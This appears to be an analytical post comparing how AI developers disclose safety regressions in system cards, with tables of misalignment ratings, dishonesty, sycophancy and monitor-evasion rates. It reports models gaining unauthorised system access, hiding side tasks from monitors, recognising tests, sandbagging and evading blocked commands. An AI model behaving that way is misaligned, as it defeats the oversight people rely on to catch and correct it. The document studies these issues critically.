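Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models have gone up over time, in two ways. It first reported increases within the category "very low" and then moved to the next category. The ratings were as follows:

| Date | Models covered | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
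| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnets |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, then Opus 5.5 | Low |

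The February rating comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the one for July.

The move to "low" does not mean that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made the change in August, more than a month before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic also rated the same underlying model differently before and after the change. It had judged Fable 5's risk to be very low, and the August report covers Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards.

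The August report also covers Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic said it raised the rating because of greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests, rather than because of Model 2's power. It added that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating for the models in the report.

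A change of definition does not explain the rise either. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) used the heading "Sabotage" for this risk, while the August report used "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", which sounds broader. But Anthropic had already used almost the same wording in the Sonnet 5 card in June, when it still rated the risk as very low. The August report has sections on new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none on a new threshold for misalignment.

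Anthropic's confidence in its own assessment changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic acknowledged in a later analysis that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

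The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence. This distinction is hard to maintain because the incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic's tests work, which is a good reason for greater uncertainty.

The same doubts apply to the earlier ratings, which relied on similar tests. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January. Anthropic did not know about this incident when it rated Opus 4.6 as very low risk.

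For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" although the model had become better at acting covertly. On LinuxArena, a test of this ability, Mythos 5.1 succeeded between 1.6 and 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it has since strengthened its main monitor, which now uses Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.6. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 22% when it did not. Against the old monitor, Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time whether or not it reasoned first.

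So the stronger monitor offset the stronger model in one setting but not in the other. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at release. That conclusion is reasonable for the first setting but generous for the second, where the success rate rose by almost half.

### Claude models assessing Claude models

Claude models did much of the testing and monitoring behind these results. For Opus 4.6, a version of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training held the audit conversations and scored them. Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from training and rated them for worrying behaviour. Opus 4.5 also monitored about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took when Anthropic's staff used it for coding.

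Using Claude models to grade Claude models allows far more behaviour to be checked than people could read, but the grader and the model being tested may have the same blind spots. If Opus 4.5 does not recognise a certain kind of deception, it may miss that deception in every Claude model it grades. As with OpenAI's monitor, comparing two models does not remove this error if the newer one hides its misbehaviour better.

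To guard against Claude graders favouring Claude models, Anthropic ran a smaller audit with Petri in which Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 questioned the models, while Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the transcripts. Averaged across the three graders, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 ranked at or near the top on safety. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the good scores, though models from all three companies could still share blind spots.

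In an exercise to test its audit, Anthropic trained some models to be dangerously misaligned. The scores alone could not always distinguish these models from ones that were merely erratic, so human reviewers still had to read the transcripts.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 for an overall judgement of Opus 4.6, after giving it access to internal messages and most of the test results. Opus 4.5 described "genuine progress on alignment" but also "a notable overeagerness to complete tasks", and named the weaker safeguards on graphical desktops as the most significant concern. Anthropic considered this "largely fair", but said that Claude did not yet have the skills to be an independent authority on the subject.

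Similar reviews now appear regularly. The cards for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 each have a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", and the August risk report has one too. The review of Opus 4.6 was critical, so these reviews are not always favourable to the new model. But a reviewer that relies on the company's own test results cannot correct for tests the company did not run.

A more direct conflict arose when Opus 4.6 worked on its own evaluation. Anthropic says it used the model extensively to debug its test software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tests, and warns that teams under pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

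Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It thought its current training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped to fix some of the tests used to look for those goals. Reports from Anthropic's staff and tests by outsiders are more independent, but they cover less.

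Outside testers also had little time. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, and the card was out by 6 February. In Apollo's first tests, the model's output often included statements that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. These would have taken too long, so it gave no formal assessment.

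thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Peter Wildeford, who criticised Anthropic for letting the model debug its own evaluation infrastructure. Wildeford called for independent evaluators "with real authority". Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the practice, since outsiders would have had no other way to find out about it. Disclosure does not remove the conflict, however, and more powerful models would be better able to exploit it.

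### What worsened and what improved

The table lists the main changes in behaviour, along with the earlier models used for each comparison.

| Model | Compared with | What worsened | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Overstepping on graphical desktops; ability to hide side tasks; slightly more acting against its operator on moral grounds | Cheating on impossible coding tasks; destructive actions in coding; refusals to help with safety research |
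| Claude Mythos Preview | Earlier Claude models | Overall misalignment risk, because of greater capability | Overall alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Recent Claude models | Responses on suicide and self-harm | Resistance to attacks in coding and computer use, against one of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview but not the other |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Susceptibility to harmful system prompts and prefill attacks; discouraging or moralising replies | Most alignment measures, including flattery and invented facts |
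| Claude Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | No new concerning properties, according to Anthropic | Overall misaligned behaviour |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 and other recent models | Overall misaligned behaviour (against Opus 5); cooperation with misuse; honesty under pressure | Respecting explicit limits; false claims of finished work |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 and other recent models | Refusing malicious requests as an agent; requests about surveillance, influence operations and illegal drugs | Nearly every audit measure; staying within limits; conversations about biological weapons |

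## What Google, xAI, Meta and the open-weight developers report

Other developers tend to say less than OpenAI and Anthropic about how a new model's behaviour compares with its predecessor's. Google gives the size of each change but not the rates behind it. xAI, which makes Grok, usually reports rates for both models but rarely comments when a rate gets worse. Many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer general warnings instead of test results.

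### Google's changes without rates

The table of safety tests in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports each result only as a change from an earlier model. On one automated test of whether replies follow Google's content policies, the change is −0.33%. Google describes these numbers as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which presumably means percentage points. The minus sign appears to mean fewer violations, since Google concludes that the model outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro on safety.

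A fall of 0.33 points could mean that violations halved, from 0.66% to 0.33%, or that they hardly changed, from 20.33% to 20%. A rise of the same size would be just as hard to interpret.

Readers also need the number of requests to tell whether the change is noise. If both models violated the policies about 1% of the time on 1,000 requests each, a difference of 0.33 points would be smaller than one standard error (about 0.45 points). On 100,000 requests each, it would be more than seven standard errors and almost certainly real.

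One advantage of Google's format is that readers who see only the difference between two models can't mistakenly compare rates from cards that used different graders. But Google could print both models' rates next to the difference without the reader losing anything.

The baseline is also not entirely clear. Google names Gemini 3.0 Pro in the text, but a footnote on tone in the web version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, still gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison. Another footnote explains a change to the order of tests in the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a different model. Google probably carried both notes over from older cards. Google refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its evaluation approach and safety policies.

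Google kept the format in August for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which it says "performs similarly" to Gemini 3.6 Flash on safety and tone. Google's index of *Model cards* gives the dates of the Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards as 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. With releases this close together, a slow decline could easily be spread over several cards. Readers could add up the changes if Google kept the test the same, but they still wouldn't know the starting rate.

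The index lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon as updated on 13 October. It gives only one date for each card, so it doesn't show when Google first published a card that has since been updated.

The tests of content, tone and refusals also leave out much of the behaviour that got worse in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. A model could improve on all three and still delete files without permission or lie about having finished a task.

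### The Gemini 2.5 reports

Google's reporting practices drew criticism in 2025. Press reports that spring claimed that Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash on some of Google's own safety tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report for the whole family, states that the models "maintain robust Safety metrics" compared with the 2.0 and 1.5 generations, while improving dramatically in helpfulness and tone. The two accounts could both be true, because "robust" does not rule out a decline and a statement about the family can be fair even if one model got worse. Readers would have needed the figures for Flash to tell whether it had regressed.

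Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, noted in Fortune that the card lacked key results, such as details of attempts to trick the model into helping with biological weapons. He suggested that Google either had not finished its tests or was holding the results back until the model left its "preview" stage.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) counted the pages developers gave to safety. A 17-page Google card had two pages on safety tests, eight on the most severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations. Google had said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, so readers depend on the short cards for the models in between.

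### Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless", as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI published a card the following month, and its next flagship card included a comparison.

That comparison was unfavourable. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) gives results on MASK, a test of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. Testers ask the model what it believes in a separate, neutral conversation and count a lie if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief. The testers also measured sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer.

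| Rate (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |

The first rise in dishonesty, of six points, is probably real. With 1,000 questions per model, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy roughly tripled.

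xAI mentions neither rise in the text. It writes instead that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies" and that training against sycophancy reduced sycophancy. Both statements may be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with a version that had not had this training, but they don't answer the question of whether Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4. The text also refers readers to the wrong table for the MASK results. The Decoder found the right one and reported both declines.

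xAI did disclose a different problem in the same card. In earlier cards it had reported refusal rates as multilingual when it had tested only English prompts, so it warned that the new rates were not comparable with the old ones.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) compares the new model's dishonesty and sycophancy results with Grok 4's but omits Grok 4.1's. The dishonesty rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. Including Grok 4.1 would have made the improvement look larger, but it would also have shown that dishonesty rose between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. xAI says it used a modified version of the MASK honesty benchmark, yet Grok 4's score is the same as in the older card. If xAI copied that score, part of the improvement could come from the change to the test.

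Grok 4.1 does appear in another table, which gives results from an automated behavioural audit based on Petri. In chat, Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of the audit's scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4 and 14% for Grok 4.20. The results showing this regression appeared five months after Grok 4.1's release, in the card for the model that replaced it.

xAI did acknowledge one regression in Grok 4.20. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the model went along with it in 32% of cases, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI called this a side effect of better instruction following, which is a plausible explanation because a model that obeys system prompts more faithfully will also obey bad ones.

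Readers can see two larger changes only by comparing both cards. On AgentHarm, a test in which users ask an agent to carry out fraud, cybercrime and similar tasks, Grok 4.1 complied 14% of the time when it reasoned first, and Grok 4.20 complied 30% of the time. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 33%. The newer card's table has no column for an earlier model on either test. In both cards, xAI wrote that its safety training could "greatly improve the adversarial robustness" of the system.

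Some of the increase may come from a change in test conditions. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt from its products and does not say whether it did the same for Grok 4.20. But xAI should have explained the more than sixfold increase in successful attacks, even if a change in the test caused it.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI now trades as SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026), and Forkast criticised it for doing so without a card. A card followed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* plots Grok 4.3 on a chart of AI research ability but gives no earlier Grok's results in its safety sections.

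The dishonesty rate in that card is 0.67%, about a fortieth of Grok 4.20's 27%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because SpaceXAI had changed the grading of MASK so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The new grading may well be a better measure, but without an older model's score under it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from a change in the model's behaviour.

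SpaceXAI's August *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists results for both models on most safety tests. Five of the rates that got worse and three that improved are below.

| Rate (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Compliance with StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures in self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
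| Unsupported or invented claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Compliance under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Compliance with harmful requests in general | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Compliance with harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |

SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably than Grok 4.5", which is true of the tests in that part of the card. The company does not comment on any of the five rates that rose. All five are low, and the change in sycophancy is too small to matter, but the dishonesty rate nearly tripled. If the test still had about 1,000 questions, Grok 4.5 lied in about 7 answers and Grok 4.6 in about 19. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

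SpaceXAI revised the card five days after publication. Its list of changes includes corrected results for dishonesty and self-harm but not the old values. The revised card also omits a test of "epistemic bias", which measures whether a model favours one side of a contentious issue. In the original card, Grok 4.5 showed this bias 20.4% of the time, by far the highest rate in the section on behaviour, and the revised card gives no figure that could show whether this changed.

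At least one capability result in the Grok 4.5 card was probably wrong. The card gives scores of 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5 on a test of web research, identical to their scores on an unrelated test of prediction from databases. In the Grok 4.6 card, the web research scores for the same two models are 84.8% and 85.3%. Most likely, somebody pasted in the wrong chart. The mistake did not make Grok look better, but SpaceXAI did not mention it when it published the new scores.

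Even so, SpaceXAI's August card is more useful than Google's format for finding regressions, because it gives both rates and lets readers make the comparison that the text omits.

### Meta and the open-weight developers

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025) compared what developers had reported about dangerous abilities and safeguards. Meta said only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do with Llama 3.1, without giving results. Alibaba published basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards in place, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. All three developers have since released newer models.

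Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. Testing at both stages would also help reveal regressions. If a new model complies with more harmful requests but the developer adds a stronger filter, a test of the whole product may show no change. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter, so they would get the full regression.

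Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did a broader survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched the available cards for safety-related terms. Of these models, 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no test method or observed failures. A keyword search counts such disclaimers as safety information, so the 75.2% is a poor measure of how many developers published test results.

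Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than most, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. In the researchers' regressions, a model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered.

Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models shaped theirs, for instance by generating its training data. This makes it harder even to define a regression. If a small company fine-tunes (trains further) a Llama model on customer-service conversations, and the result refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original, the relevant predecessor is Meta's model, which the company may never have tested.

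### What the systematic reviews measured

For the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues rated how completely 100 Hugging Face model cards covered 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and performance tests. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability (how the model works internally).

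A search tool collected public documents on each topic for 50 models, and three AI models rated the coverage by majority vote. Coverage of deception was worth up to 4 of each model's 100 points, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for invented facts and 58% for child safety.

These scores are of limited use for judging whether a developer flags regressions. A model's version history counts for only 1 point in 100, and developers earn points for discussing a topic whether or not their conclusions fit the numbers. xAI was among the developers scoring around 80%, and Grok 4.1 was one of five leading models whose documentation the researchers reviewed by hand. They said its card concentrated on refusals, robustness and dangerous capabilities, and did not mention the rises in dishonesty and sycophancy that the card did not point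 out.

A second review, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), rated the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. It found that 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported, 45.6% partially supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

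The claims came from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. They did not come from the leading laboratories' own system cards, so the 26.3% should not be applied to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An unsupported claim may still be true, because Mahule measured whether readers could verify it.

### When a card reports no regression

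A card that reports no regressions is more reassuring if the developer was likely to report them. Suppose 50 of 100 behaviours got worse. If one developer reports 40 of those 50, then 10 of the 60 behaviours it doesn't mention (17%) got worse. If another reports only 5, then 45 of the 95 it doesn't mention (47%) got worse. A reader learns almost nothing from the second developer's silence about a behaviour, because the chance that it got worse was already 50% before they read the card.

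The number of tests also affects how likely a card is to show no declines. If nothing has changed between two models, each score is about as likely to fall slightly as to rise. The chance of no declines is then about one in eight with three independent tests, and about one in a million with 20. So if a card reports 20 precise comparisons and no declines, either the model improved on nearly everything or the developer left something out. Cards that list several regressions, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1, look more like the normal result of honestly testing many behaviours, though a developer that discloses less may get better headlines.

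The number of regressions a card reports is still a poor measure of the developer's honesty. A developer could list five trivial declines and leave out a serious one, and a model with many regressions may just be worse. It is more useful to check whether the developer names the tests it ran, gives both models' rates and sample sizes, and comments on the largest declines. The Grok 4.6 card names its tests but gives only half of the information on rates and sample sizes, and it doesn't comment on the largest declines.

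## When a lower rate of misbehaviour is not an improvement

The rate of misbehaviour reported in a system card can fall even though the model behaves no better in use. One cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will score better than it should. The other cause is a model writing down less of its reasoning. Graders often read the chain of thought, so they may catch less misbehaviour when it contains less. Both are serious concerns for GPT-6 Astra, which mentions tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and reveals less in its reasoning.

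### How often Astra mentioned a test

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the models' reasoning, and found them in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

OpenAI then excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still drew about 57% fewer severity-3 flags on the rest. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol showed awareness in 4.76% of its runs, and a similar exclusion moved its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol only from 36% to 37%.

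Astra's stated awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain its lead over Sol. Astra mentioned a test on about 5,200 of the 54,218 tasks. At Sol's average rate of 0.135%, those tasks would produce about seven serious flags. Even if Astra behaved well on all of them only because it suspected a test, adding seven flags would raise its total from 34 to 41, still far below Sol's 73.

The exclusion does much less to rule out the effect of suspicion that Astra did not write down, because tasks with unwritten suspicion stay in the data. If Astra never misbehaved seriously when it suspected a test, and otherwise misbehaved as often as Sol, it would have to suspect a test on about 53% of tasks to explain the whole fall in flags. It would then be mentioning its suspicion on fewer than one in five of the tasks where it had one.

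OpenAI has some evidence that the simulation was not easy to recognise. Given pairs of real and simulated endings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the real one only 57.4% of the time. It would get about that score by identifying the real ending in 15% of the pairs and guessing on the rest. Astra saw one session at a time, with no real version for comparison, which should have made recognition harder. But Astra may be better than Sol at noticing oddities, and a model that suspects a test can change its behaviour even if it has no good grounds for the suspicion.

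### Awareness that a model does not mention

If the grader labels the statements correctly, the rate of stated awareness is a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that it has. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Some of Astra's gain over Sol may come from problems it saw in training, but recognising a test probably takes far less work than solving one of these problems.

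A drop in how often a model mentions being tested can therefore also be mistaken for an improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but thezvi quotes Anthropic's warning that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The UK institute likewise found that Opus 4.6 brought up tests less often than its predecessor but was better at recognising them when asked.

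The same problem arises with later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates that model's awareness and that monitors miss reasoning the model never writes out. It praises the card's thoroughness but concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. It does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Anthropic looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested even when it didn't say so. It used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, on a test that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone. The oracle described 50 random points in each response, and Anthropic counted the response as aware if even one description suggested awareness. By this measure awareness was very common, and it often appeared in responses that never mentioned a test.

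That counting rule probably inflates the rate. If the oracle wrongly detected awareness at 2% of points, and its errors were independent, it would label 64% of responses with no awareness as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The result is still good evidence that unstated awareness exists, but not a reliable estimate of how common it is.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Anthropic also tested whether awareness affects behaviour, by weakening the model's internal signal that it is in a test. The experiment on Opus 4.6 worked like this:

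1. Anthropic gave the model pairs of statements that differed in whether they described a test. In one pair, the first statement described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user.
2. It recorded the model's internal activity for both statements and subtracted one from the other, which left a pattern associated with testing.
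3. It weakened that pattern while the model went through the automated behavioural audit and several other tests.
4. As a control, it did the same with unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

Anthropic tried suppressing four patterns related to testing or fiction, and one had a clear effect. With it suppressed, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less and its misaligned behaviour in the audit rose moderately. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most, with smaller increases in unprompted deception of users and power-seeking. Suppressing unrelated patterns had much smaller effects, so the rise was not just from interfering with the model.

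In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero. So did sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users. At least for blackmail, this is less reassuring than it looks, because the oracle still found a fairly high rate of unstated awareness of the test after Anthropic's suppression had almost stopped the model from mentioning it.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the rise in the audit, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its test results suggest. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would also do this in real use, and the suppression removed a useful habit.

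With the pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 normally did, though less than Sonnet 4.5. Suppression might have raised Opus 4.5's rate too, so this does not show that Opus 4.6 is worse. To check for a regression, a developer has to apply the same suppression to both models.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Mythos Preview, and the effect appears to have been larger for Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter in the Opus 4.7 card and printed its review. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, one of Anthropic's main concerns listed in the review was that suppression increased deception more than it had in recent earlier models. The quoted passage gives no rates, so it supports the claim that the effect was larger but doesn't show by how much.

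An apparent improvement can be a regression if suppression raises misbehaviour more in the newer model than in the older one. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2.0% of test conversations normally and 2.2% with suppression, while its successor misbehaves in 1.8% and 2.6%. The rate falls by a tenth in the ordinary test but rises in the test with suppression. If suppression brings the models closer to their behaviour in real use, the successor is worse.

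### How much a grader would have to miss

The other possible error is in the grader. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of tasks multiplied by the true rate of misbehaviour and by the share of misbehaviour the grader catches. Astra and Sol did the same tasks, so:

34 ÷ 73 = (Astra's true rate ÷ Sol's true rate) × (Astra's detection rate ÷ Sol's detection rate)

The left side is 0.466, so the size of the real improvement depends on how well the grader detected each model's misbehaviour:

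| Detection for Astra, as a share of detection for Sol | Astra's true rate of serious misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 53% lower than Sol's |
| 80% | 42% lower |
| 60% | 22% lower |
| 47% | The same |
| 40% | 16% higher |

A smaller drop in detection would still cast doubt on the improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of flags runs up to 0.70, so if detection had fallen to 70% of its former level, the data could no longer rule out that the two models misbehaved equally often. That drop would also explain the whole fall in milder flags.

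The rate of flagged misbehaviour can also fall because the monitor raises fewer false alarms. In one set of OpenAI's monitorability tests, on impossible coding tasks, the monitor wrongly suspected Sol more often than Astra because Sol's reasoning looked more suspicious, even when its final work was acceptable. If the same happened in the simulation, some of Sol's 73 flags were mistakes, and the rate fell partly because Astra's reasoning looked less suspicious.

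### What the grader saw

OpenAI says it determined misalignment in the simulation "by judging the model's chain of thought". Its published examples also describe commands and database connections, so the monitor may have had access to Astra's actions as well. The monitor OpenAI uses on real traffic has access to both the chain of thought and the actions.

In either case, the grader was probably worse at detecting misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. Monitors in OpenAI's monitorability tests were also generally worse at detecting it in Astra, except when they saw only actions and final answers.

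Those tests do not show how far detection fell, because their score also depends on how often a monitor correctly clears good behaviour. They also cover other tasks. In its chapters on alignment and monitorability, OpenAI does not report what share of Astra's severity-3 actions the simulation's grader catches.

The detection rates OpenAI publishes vary too much to settle the question. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with full access caught every successful attack. When it told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being caught, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers but nearly all of Sol's. Astra's detection rate was far above the 47% threshold in the first test and far below it in the second. Neither test covered ordinary coding, where nobody tells the model to hide anything.

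The closest match is the monitor's 97.6% success rate on known severity-3 transcripts in the GPT-5.5 card. However, the transcripts came from earlier models, and the test could not include misbehaviour that nobody had noticed.

Undercounting is a bigger worry for deception than for deleted files. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. Subtler failures, such as deliberately doing a job badly, can look like honest mistakes unless the reasoning reveals the motive. In the simulation, Astra's mild flags fell for deception and concealed uncertainty, which are hard to judge from actions alone, while flags for searching for credentials rose. That fits undercounting, but flags for exfiltration also fell, and sending data out is usually visible in a model's actions.

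Anthropic's sabotage tests show how much a monitor's success can depend on what a model writes. When told to carry out a harmful side task, Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. With reasoning turned on and readable by the monitor, Opus 4.6 succeeded without detection in 18% of runs, significantly more than earlier models. With reasoning turned off, the rate instead fell from 26% for Opus 4.5 to 16% for Opus 4.6.

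Some OpenAI staff are worried about the trend. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability has "no good substitute now". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety-related tasks it dislikes. Both have inside knowledge, but their quoted comments don't include rates that could be used to correct the figures in the card.

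### Gains on tests that resemble a known incident

Critics also point to where Astra improved most. The table orders OpenAI's main comparisons by the size of the fall in misbehaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Following instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Evading a blocked command | 5% | 0% | 100% |
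| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Misaligned outcomes at work, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Serious flags in simulated coding | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

OpenAI based the first two tests on what it learned from the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company's systems. Both scores fell to zero, while misbehaviour in everyday work fell by about half to two-thirds. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, said he did not find the near-zero rates encouraging. Transformer quotes him as saying they suggest OpenAI is "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives".

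If he is right, Astra has learned to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI looks for, but would still misbehave where it expected nobody to notice. The test of blocked commands does not rule this out. Although the test has no direct link to the incident, the block itself is a strong sign to Astra that something is checking its actions.

OpenAI's clarifications of 9 September about how these tests relate to Astra's training address part of this criticism, because they indicate that Astra is unlikely to have memorised the tests. But the penalties for cheating in other training tasks could have taught Astra either to respect limits or to respect them only when it might get caught, and its scores would be the same in both cases.

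On the same day, OpenAI clarified that it measures metagaming, meaning reasoning about grading and monitoring, only where a model writes that reasoning in its chain of thought. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on the reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. OpenAI used another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to look for both, and warned that the labels cannot establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour. It also said that readers can treat a test in which the model reasons this way like one whose questions the model saw in training.

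By that standard, the planted-target result should be given much less weight. OpenAI found significantly more metagaming there than in the coding simulation. Astra's was mostly reasoning about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the planted target had been set up, yet it attacked in more than half of cases, so suspecting a trap does not always stop a model from attacking. Suspicion can even make behaviour worse, because a model that concludes nothing is real may take less care.

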